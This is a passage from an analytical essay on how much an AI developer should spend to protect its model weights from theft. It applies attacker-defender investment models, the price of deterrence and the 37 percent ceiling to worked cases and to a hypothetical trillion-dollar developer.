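*Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) models an attacker who responds to the defender's spending. It simplifies a RAND model of weapons deployment from about 1951. The defender moves first and spends z, which sets the chance s that a single attempt succeeds. The attacker sees s and chooses how many attempts, y, to make.

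1. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^y.

2. Success is worth G to the attacker and each attempt costs c, so the attacker chooses y to maximise G[1 − (1 − s)^y] − cy.

3. The attacker keeps adding attempts until another one is worth only what it costs, which happens when G(1 − s)^y·ln(1/(1 − s)) = c. Each attempt is worth less than the last, because it matters only if all the others fail.

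4. If even the first attempt isn't worth its cost, the attacker makes none. This is the case when s is at or below

s_P = 1 − e^(−c/G)

5. If s is higher than that, the chance of a theft after the attacker's best response is

1 − c/(G·ln(1/(1 − s)))

If G is ten times c, for example, the attacker gives up once s falls to 9.5 percent. These formulas allow fractional attempts. An attacker limited to whole attempts gives up at 10 percent, because a 10 percent chance of gaining 10c is worth exactly c.

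Ebel and Mitra call the spending that brings s down to s_P the price of deterrence. They prove that only three kinds of choice can be best for the defender: paying that price ("all in"), spending less and still facing attacks ("some"), or spending nothing ("none"). The proof covers a broad set of log-convex breach functions, including both of Gordon and Loeb's families.

This model has no separate t, so L is the full loss from a theft, λ. To compare the two models, the examples below assume that the original model has a single attempt that is certain to happen (t = 1).

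### Three cases

Let S = 0.75/(z + 1), so an attempt has a 75 percent chance of success without any security spending, and the first unit of spending halves that chance. Each attempt costs the attacker one unit. If L and G are both 10, the expected loss without any spending is 7.5 in the original model, and the best budget is 1.74, or 23 percent of that loss. The next table shows what happens at this and other budgets if the attacker can respond.

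| Spending | Chance per attempt | Attempts | Chance of theft | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1.9 | 93% | 9.28 |
| 1.74 | 27% | 3.6 | 69% | 8.61 |
| 2.15 | 24% | 3.7 | 63% | 8.47 |
| 4 | 15% | 3.0 | 38% | 7.85 |
| 6.88 | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | 6.88 |

Spending 1.74 cuts the chance that each attempt succeeds by almost two thirds, but the attacker nearly doubles the number of attempts, so the chance of a theft falls by only a quarter. A rise in attacks after a developer improves its security therefore doesn't show that the money was wasted. Attempts peak when spending reaches 2.15 and then decline. (The 2022 version of the paper, *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, mistakenly puts the peak at 6.88.) The defender's best choice is to pay the full price of deterrence. That price is 92 percent of the expected loss in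 the original model, or 74 percent of the 9.28 that the defender actually expects to lose if it does nothing.

The attacker has a limit much like the 37 percent rule. However vulnerable the target is, the attacker never spends more than G/e in total, or about 37 percent of what success would be worth.

The other two cases change only the stakes:

| Loss (L) | Attacker's gain (G) | Best budget, original model | Price of deterrence | Expected loss with no spending | Best choice |
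|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.74 | 6.88 | 9.28 | All in |
| 10 | 100 | 1.74 | 74.4 | 9.93 | None |
| 100 | 100 | 7.66 | 74.4 | 99.3 | All in |

In the second case, the attacker wants the prize so much that deterrence costs seven times what the defender could lose. Spending less isn't worthwhile either. The original model's budget of 1.74 would lower the chance of theft only from 99 to 97 percent, which saves 0.24. In the third case, deterrence costs the same but prevents a much larger loss, so it is worth buying even at nearly ten times the original model's budget.

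The 37 percent bound fails in all three cases even though the breach function is log-convex. The bound applies to the chance that one attempt succeeds, while the defender cares about the chance of a theft after the attacker has responded. That chance falls almost linearly as spending rises. In the first case, each unit of spending removes about 13 or 14 percentage points until the chance reaches zero. When risk falls this way, the best budget can approach the whole expected loss, as Willemson found for similar functions. Ebel and Mitra replace the bound with a higher ceiling, the expected loss after the attacker's best response to no extra spending. This ceiling can be close to L.

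With this breach function, the defender should spend the full amount if L is more than about 75 percent of G, and nothing if L is less than about 64 percent of G. An intermediate budget is best only between those thresholds, and its advantage there is small. For example, if L is 70 and G is 100, the best budget is 0.25, and it saves less than 0.01.

A different breach function can reverse these answers. Suppose the first unit of spending still halves the attacker's chance of success, and each later unit halves it again. In the second case, the spending needed to deter the attacker drops from 74.4 units to 6.2, and the defender should spend that amount instead of nothing.

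A small change in vulnerability can affect the best budget just as much. In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, the defender stands to lose $100,000, the attacker stands to gain $70,000, and each attempt costs the attacker $3,500. With a class I function (α = 0.0001, β = 1.1), the best budget rises with vulnerability (v) to about $95,000 at v = 0.65, then drops to zero. Above about v = 0.92 it is positive again, but never more than about $650. The original model would recommend about $15,500 on either side of the drop. RAND rates attacks on weights in bands of 20 percentage points, which are too coarse to show a developer which side of such a drop it is on.

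In *Income, interdependence, and substitution effects affecting incentives for security investment*, Hausken finds a similar rise and fall with a different model. A firm spends the most on security when the average attack level is a quarter of the return it requires from security. Once the average attack level reaches that return, the firm spends nothing unless formal rules require it to.

### What a state can spend and what it gains

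According to RAND, the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for training, and estimates for North Korea are around $400 million to $800 million. A single operation in RAND's top class, OC5, can cost up to $1 billion, and even the most advanced states rarely run one.

The next table uses the top of RAND's cost range for three classes of attacker, with invented gains.

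| Attacker | Cost of one attempt | Gain from the weights | Chance per attempt that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime syndicate (OC3) | $1 million | $20 million | 4.9% |
| State, standard operations (OC4) | $10 million | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| State, top-priority operations (OC5) | $1 billion | $10 billion | 9.5% |

The cheaper operations are much harder to deter because the state can pay for many failed attempts. Suppose a developer cuts an OC4 operation's chance of success to 1 percent, which is far better than the "likely" protection that defines SL4. The state's best response is to make about 230 attempts at a total cost of $2.3 billion, which gives it a 90 percent chance of getting the weights.

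No state could realistically aim that many operations at one company. RAND thinks a leading cyber power can run 100 or more OC4 operations in a year. If 20 of them targeted this developer, the chance of a theft would be 18 percent. The limit is tighter for OC5 operations. With the gain and cost in the table, an attacker in the model makes up to 3.7 attempts, which would use up the Department of Defense's entire 2020 budget for cyber operations. A state that can afford only one such attempt is closer to the original model, which assumes a single attack.

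The cost of deterring the OC4 operations depends on the part of the breach function with the least evidence. Suppose an attempt now succeeds 90 percent of the time and the first $10 million of security spending halves that rate. If every further $10 million also halves it, reaching 0.1 percent costs about $98 million. If the function is class I with β = 1, so that each halving costs twice as much as the last, reaching 0.1 percent costs $9 billion.

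Whether that is worth paying depends on the developer's loss, which may have little to do with the state's gain. *Rational Theory of Information Security Battle* (Goto and Tatsumi, 2016) adds a reward for attackers to the Gordon–Loeb model and treats the contest as zero-sum, so the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. This assumption suits stolen money much better than copied weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stealing a developer's research insights could save an adversary years of AI development, and note that the weights reveal some of those insights. A state could value the time saved at many billions of dollars even if the developer kept every customer.

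A developer could face the second case if an intelligence agency wanted its weights for hacking. In the earlier illustration of such a theft, the developer lost $0.1 billion and everyone else lost $10 billion. No developer would spend $9 billion on deterrence to avoid losing $0.1 billion, but a government that counted the full $10.1 billion loss would find deterrence just worth the cost.

A developer can more easily profit from deterring a commercial thief than a spy. A rival that takes the developer's customers gains roughly what the developer loses, or less if it has to cut prices to win them. The developer's loss L is therefore at least as large as the thief's gain G, as in the first and third cases. So a self-interested developer may pay to deter rivals but do little about spies.

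### Attempts that succeed or fail together

The large budgets in the first and third cases depend on the attempts being independent. If all attempts exploit the same weakness, they all fail if one does, so the attacker gains nothing by trying again and makes at most one attempt. In the first case, the defender can deter that attempt for 6.5, or spend 1.74 and accept a 27 percent chance of theft, for a total cost of 4.48. The second option is better and matches the original model's answer. In the third case, the best budget also returns to the original 7.66.

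Real attempts on weights are probably somewhere in between. Bribing an employee and tampering with a chip have little in common, so failing at one is little evidence that the other would fail. Twenty deceptive emails to the same staff are much more alike. A failed attempt can also change the odds of later ones, because the developer may notice it and repair the flaw, or the attacker may learn from it how the network is laid out. Ebel and Mitra's model includes neither effect, because s stays the same for every attempt.

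### Guessing what the weights are worth to a thief

The defender has to know G and c to calculate the price of deterrence. In the first case, suppose the defender pays 6.88 because it believes G is 10, but the weights are really worth 20 to the attacker. The attacker isn't deterred, and the chance of a theft is 50 percent. Spending and expected loss add up to 11.88, compared with 9.64 if the defender had spent nothing. The error does less damage if G is really 12, because the chance of a theft is then 17 percent and the total is 8.55, which is still below 9.64.

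Ebel and Mitra point out that either side could try to mislead the other about L and G. But an AI developer advertises how capable its models are to attract customers and investors, and in doing so it also tells thieves that the weights are worth stealing.

For spending to deter an attacker, the attacker also has to know s. In Kanai and Matsuura's model, spending deters attackers before they choose a target only once it raises the firm's public rating. A published assessment that a developer protects its weights at SL4 could work the same way. But attackers can also use low ratings to choose targets, and the December 2026 reports that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 may already have helped them do so. Without a rating, a state might find out how good the security is only by attacking it, in which case the developer's spending would not deter the attempt.

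### An attacker who ignores the cost

Deterrence works only on an attacker who weighs the cost against the gain. Ebel and Mitra suggest a worst-case analysis for attackers who might be irrational, but leave it to later work. A rational state agency can also be impossible to deter if it has orders to get a particular model and a budget that it can't spend on anything else.

Suppose an attacker in the first case makes four attempts whatever the odds. A defender who spends 6.88 still faces a 33 percent chance of theft, and its total cost of 10.2 is higher than the 9.96 it would expect to lose by doing nothing. The best budget is about 3, which brings the total cost to 8.6. That budget is 30 percent of the expected loss, within the 37 percent limit.

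Before paying for deterrence, the developer therefore needs to judge whether an attacker would ever give up. Criminals who want money probably would, but states are harder to judge. They seldom run OC5 operations, which suggests that they ration their best teams, but a frontier model could be one of the few targets for which they make an exception.

### Making attempts more expensive

Instead of lowering s, a defender can raise c, the attacker's cost per attempt. In the first case, doubling c means that an s of 18 percent is low enough to deter the attacker, rather than 9.5 percent, and the price of deterrence falls from 6.88 to 3.14. The defender should therefore be willing to pay up to the difference, 3.74, for a measure that doubles c. In the second case, c would have to rise about 7.5-fold before the defender should spend enough to deter the attacker.

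Ebel and Mitra mention one such measure, moving target defence, in which a defender periodically reconfigures its network. An attacker who has spent months mapping the old layout then has to start almost from scratch. Ebel and Mitra describe the measure as effective but expensive, and it would also interrupt the researchers who use the network. A developer can also make failure more damaging to the attacker. State attackers often reuse their tools, so a developer that catches an intrusion and publishes the method can make a valuable tool useless against other targets too. The attacker therefore has to weigh the possible loss of the tool before each attempt.

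One-time costs can also deter an attacker. Ebel and Mitra leave these out but note that real attacks may have large fixed costs. In the first case, an attacker facing a defender who spends 1.74 expects a net profit of 3.24. If the attacker first had to pay 3.5 to build its tools, it wouldn't attack, and the original model's budget would be enough for complete deterrence.

This protects a developer from newcomers better than from established intelligence agencies, which already have their tools. To use RAND's example, an agency that already has a way into a common web browser doesn't count the $500,000 it might have paid for it as a cost of the next attack. For the same reason, the table of attackers probably overstates the costs for a well-equipped state, and it would probably take a lower chance of success than the table gives to deter one.

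### Thieves who turn to another developer

Kanai and Matsuura's model covers a single firm, so attackers who avoid that firm drop out of the calculation. In reality, they may attack a competing developer with a lower rating.

This possibility gives each developer more reason to spend on security. Suppose that two developers have equally good models, that the figures of the first case apply to both, and that the attacker needs only one copy and chooses the easier target. If one developer spends 1.74, the other can avoid the attack by spending slightly more, which gives the first a reason to overtake it. Neither can safely stop until both spend the full 6.88, and a developer that then cut back would become the only target.

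Together they spend 13.8 to prevent an expected loss of 9.28, so their shareholders would have been better off if neither had spent anything. But if a theft would also cause outsiders losses of more than about 5, deterring the attacker at both developers is worth the combined spending. Competition to be the harder target could therefore offset some of the underspending that results when developers ignore harm to others.

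This effect is stronger when the developers' models are more similar. A thief who wants help with ordinary programming has many alternatives, including models anyone can download. But a developer with an unreleased model well ahead of the rest can't divert a thief who wants that model by being better protected than its competitors, because they have nothing equivalent to steal.

Diversion also matters less to a government than to a developer. A government that wants to keep a hostile state from getting any frontier model gains nothing when the thief moves from one company to another. Suppose five developers have comparable models, and an attack would succeed 5 percent of the time against each of four of them and 60 percent of the time against the fifth. A thief who knows this will attack the fifth, so the government faces a 60 percent risk. More security spending by the other four would not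 reduce that risk.

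## A worked budget for a hypothetical developer

Suppose an AI developer worth $1 trillion is deciding how much more to spend next year on protecting its weights. It already has ordinary security, it cares only about expected value, and it could suffer at most one theft in the year. The figures are assumptions, though real companies' accounts guided some of them.

The ceiling on its spending depends on two of these assumptions. One is the private loss, which is what a theft would cost the developer itself:

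- $10 billion, roughly what a developer with Anthropic's sales would lose if a leak took half its business for eight months
- $50 billion, twice the earlier estimate for a rival that catches up by stealing an unreleased model
- $200 billion, a fifth of the company's value, for a theft that lowers its prices for good

The other is the yearly probability of theft, which combines the chance of an attempt with the chance that it succeeds. A figure of 5 percent would suit a developer that few capable groups are trying to rob. At the other end, 50 percent is close to the highest rate that a clean four-year record leaves open, and 20 percent is a guess in between. The ceilings are 37 percent of the expected loss:

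| Yearly probability of theft | Private loss of $10 billion | Private loss of $50 billion | Private loss of $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.18 billion | $0.92 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 20% | $0.74 billion | $3.7 billion | $14.7 billion |
| 50% | $1.8 billion | $9.2 billion | $36.8 billion |

With both inputs low, the ceiling is about $0.18 billion. With both in the middle it is $3.7 billion, and with both high it is $37 billion, 200 times the lowest figure. The whole range comes from the inputs, since the losses differ 20-fold, the probabilities differ tenfold, and the formula takes 37 percent of their product.

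If a theft would cost outsiders four times as much as it costs the developer, about the ratio for NotPetya, every ceiling becomes five times as high. The middle one rises to about $18 billion, well above the developer's own expected loss of $10 billion.

Whether the developer should use the higher figure depends partly on its legal form. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose. Balancing these interests could mean giving them almost any weights. If a developer counted each dollar of outsiders' losses as a quarter of a dollar of its own, its ceiling would be $7.4 billion, between the lower and higher figures.

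### How the other complications move the middle case

The private expected loss in the middle case is $10 billion, and a risk-neutral developer that counts only its own losses should never spend more than that. If security improvements come only in large steps, the best budget can fall anywhere between zero and $10 billion. For example, a single project that lowers the yearly probability of theft from 20 to 2 percent is worth up to $9 billion, almost two and a half times the Gordon–Loeb ceiling. Many separate routes to the weights have a similar effect.

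The budget can also change if attackers respond to the defence. It can rise to nearly the full $10 billion if the developer can deter them, or fall to zero if deterrence costs too much.

Risk aversion hardly matters for a company this rich. Even a 5 percent chance of losing $200 billion, which has the same expected loss as the middle case, makes little difference. A risk-neutral company would pay at most $10 billion for perfect protection, and one with logarithmic utility would pay at most $11.1 billion. That difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty about the inputs.

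### Which input to measure first

To set a budget below the ceiling, the developer also needs to know how much security spending reduces the risk. Suppose each $1 billion removes 63 percent of the remaining risk. In the middle case, the best budget is then $2.3 billion, which lowers the yearly probability of theft from 20 to 2 percent. Security spending and the remaining expected loss total $3.3 billion.

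The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last column shows how much more the developer pays, in security and expected losses together, if it still spends $2.3 billion than if it had known the true figure.

| What is different from the middle case | Ceiling | Best budget | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private loss is $10 billion | $0.74 billion | $0.69 billion | $0.81 billion |
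| Private loss is $200 billion | $14.7 billion | $3.7 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Probability of theft is 5% | $0.92 billion | $0.92 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Probability of theft is 50% | $9.2 billion | $3.2 billion | $0.58 billion |
| Each $1 billion removes 18% of the remaining risk | $3.7 billion | $3.5 billion | $0.15 billion |
| Each $1 billion removes 99% of the remaining risk | $3.7 billion | $0.78 billion | $1.3 billion |
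| Outsiders lose four times as much, and their losses count | $18.4 billion | $3.9 billion | $2.4 billion |

Raising the private loss from $10 billion to $200 billion multiplies the ceiling by 20 but the best budget by only about five, because the first few billion dollars of security spending remove most of the risk.

Leaving out the harm to others is the largest mistake in the table, but whether to include it is partly a decision about whose losses count, which no measurement can settle. Of the quantities the developer could investigate, the private loss is the most worth knowing. A mistake about the probability of theft costs only about $0.6 billion in either direction, although news coverage of AI security is mostly about that probability.

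The effect of security spending ranks close behind the private loss. The ceiling doesn't depend on it, so a developer that calculated only the ceiling would have no reason to measure it. It is probably the easiest of the three to estimate, because the developer can hire people to attack its systems before and after a security purchase but can't stage a theft to find out what one would cost.

This ranking depends on how wide the ranges are. If the developer could already narrow the private loss to between $25 billion and $100 billion, misjudging that loss would cost at most $0.3 billion, and the developer should study the effect of spending first.

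### What companies spend and what SL5 might cost

A real company of this size could afford the middle ceiling. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion in October 2026, before its share sale, and its cash flow for the first half of the year at $3.9 billion. It is much harder to imagine a company paying the high ceiling of $37 billion every year, since that is more than Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which EconoTimes gives as $33.2 billion.

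In a 2020 survey by the consultancy Deloitte and the industry group FS-ISAC, financial companies spent about half a percent of revenue on cybersecurity. At that rate, a developer with Anthropic's nine-month revenue would spend about $220 million a year, less than a tenth of the best budget in the middle case, $2.3 billion. The real gap is wider, because the $220 million would have to cover all the company's security, while the $2.3 billion is only for additional protection of weights. But the survey is no guide to how much a developer should spend, because what a thief could do with an AI model has little to do with a bank's revenue.

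It is hard to find out how much frontier developers spend on protecting weights. Dina (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*, reports one security cost from Anthropic's filing. The company spent $2.75 million in 2025 to guard its chief executive, about four times his salary. Bodyguards may help protect the weights a little, since a thief could threaten someone who has authority over them, but the figure doesn't show how much Anthropic spends on securing networks and chips or vetting staff.

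Prices for the highest levels of protection are also scarce. In the essay for the Institute for Progress, Nevo puts the cost of SL5 facilities at tens of billions of dollars, but doesn't separate the cost of the security from the cost of the data centres. If a secure facility costs $30 billion, and the developer would otherwise have spent $20 billion on an ordinary data centre with the same computing power, only the extra $10 billion belongs in the security budget.

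Both figures are for equipment that lasts several years, so the developer should compare their yearly cost with the yearly ceiling. At the combined rates of return and depreciation used earlier, 13 to 53 percent, the whole facility costs $3.9 billion to $15.9 billion a year, and the extra security alone costs $1.3 billion to $5.3 billion. A middle ceiling of $3.7 billion is too low to cover the whole facility as a security measure, but it may cover the extra security. The $18 billion ceiling, which includes outside losses, is high enough to cover either.

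Nevo suggests that the government start with small pilot facilities, which would run finished models but not train new ones. They could also take in a model that proved critical to protect after it was trained. He doesn't price them separately. If they cost a few hundred million dollars, which is only a guess, a developer could justify paying for a share of one even with fairly low inputs.

### Costs that are not in the security budget

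Improving security can also take time and staff from a company's other work. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Amodei wanted the time to improve both weight security and alignment. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees away from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, in part to work on alignment. Their salaries don't change, so the accounts show no new expense, but the work they left slows.

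According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei is ready to extend the delay if the company is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This may be the same delay of more than a month described in Anthropic's prospectus, so adding the two could count one cost twice.

An upper estimate of the quarterly profit lost to a one-month delay is $860 million, and the same rough method gives about $1.2 billion for six weeks. That is half of the hypothetical developer's optimal budget in the middle case and several times the ceiling in the low case. Since part of the delay is for alignment, only part of the cost should be attributed to protecting weights, and any split would be arbitrary.

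Anthropic's shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so investors were not reacting to a newly revealed break-in. The rise is poor evidence that the delay cost nothing, because a loss of $1.2 billion is roughly 0.1 percent of the value of a trillion-dollar company, far too small to pick out from a day's other price movements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, the company has accepted losses of this kind before.

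SL5 could be much more disruptive than a six-week delay. In *Security*, Thiergart warns that the extreme separation of information typical of sensitive US government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to AI developers. She also thinks it would be very hard to get frontier engineers to move to the desert to work beside a data centre, and she considers government clearance too slow for the industry. She is unsure whether a developer could keep running a model for users at SL5 at all.

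If it couldn't, SL5 would cost the developer all the revenue from any released model it protected this way. The cost would be much smaller for an unreleased model that only the company's own researchers use, and theft of that model would probably do more damage. The developer should therefore budget for each separately, since one high level of security for everything could be a bad purchase even if it is a good one for the unreleased model.

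Even a small loss of efficiency is expensive at this scale. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's infrastructure commitments at $900.9 billion. If tighter security made that computing power 1 percent less useful, it would waste about $9 billion over the life of the contracts, and the security budget would not include that cost.

The developer can include such costs in the formula by counting them as part of z. Suppose every dollar it pays for security costs it another dollar in slower research, so that each dollar paid has to save two. The middle ceiling on cash spending then falls by half, to $1.8 billion, and the best cash budget falls from $2.3 billion to $1.6 billion.

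### Three misuses of the rule

A developer could misuse the rule by taking 37 percent of the potential loss rather than the expected loss. The potential loss includes the chance of an attempt but not the chance that it succeeds. If the middle case's 20 percent probability of theft combines a 50 percent chance of an attempt with a 40 percent chance of success, the mistake gives $9.2 billion, two and a half times the true ceiling. Taking 37 percent of the full $50 billion cost of a theft gives $18.4 billion. That happens to equal the middle ceiling with outside losses included, so a developer could easily miss the mistake.

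Treating the ceiling as a target wastes the most money when the stakes are highest. If each $1 billion removes 63 percent of the remaining risk, spending the full ceiling wastes about $0.6 billion in the middle case. In the high case, the best budget is $4.6 billion, and spending the full $37 billion wastes about $31 billion. In the low case, the first dollar saves 50 cents, so the developer shouldn't spend anything more, even though the ceiling is $184 million.

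The third misuse, applying the ceiling to total spending, can lead a developer to cut security that works. Suppose the developer already spends $2 billion a year on protecting its weights, which has reduced the yearly probability of theft to 5 percent. With a private loss of $50 billion, the ceiling on additional spending is $0.92 billion. A manager who thought this was the limit for the whole budget would cut $1.08 billion. If the breach function is the same as before, the probability of theft would rise to about 15 percent and the expected loss by $4.9 billion. The developer should instead have added about $0.9 billion to the original $2 billion.
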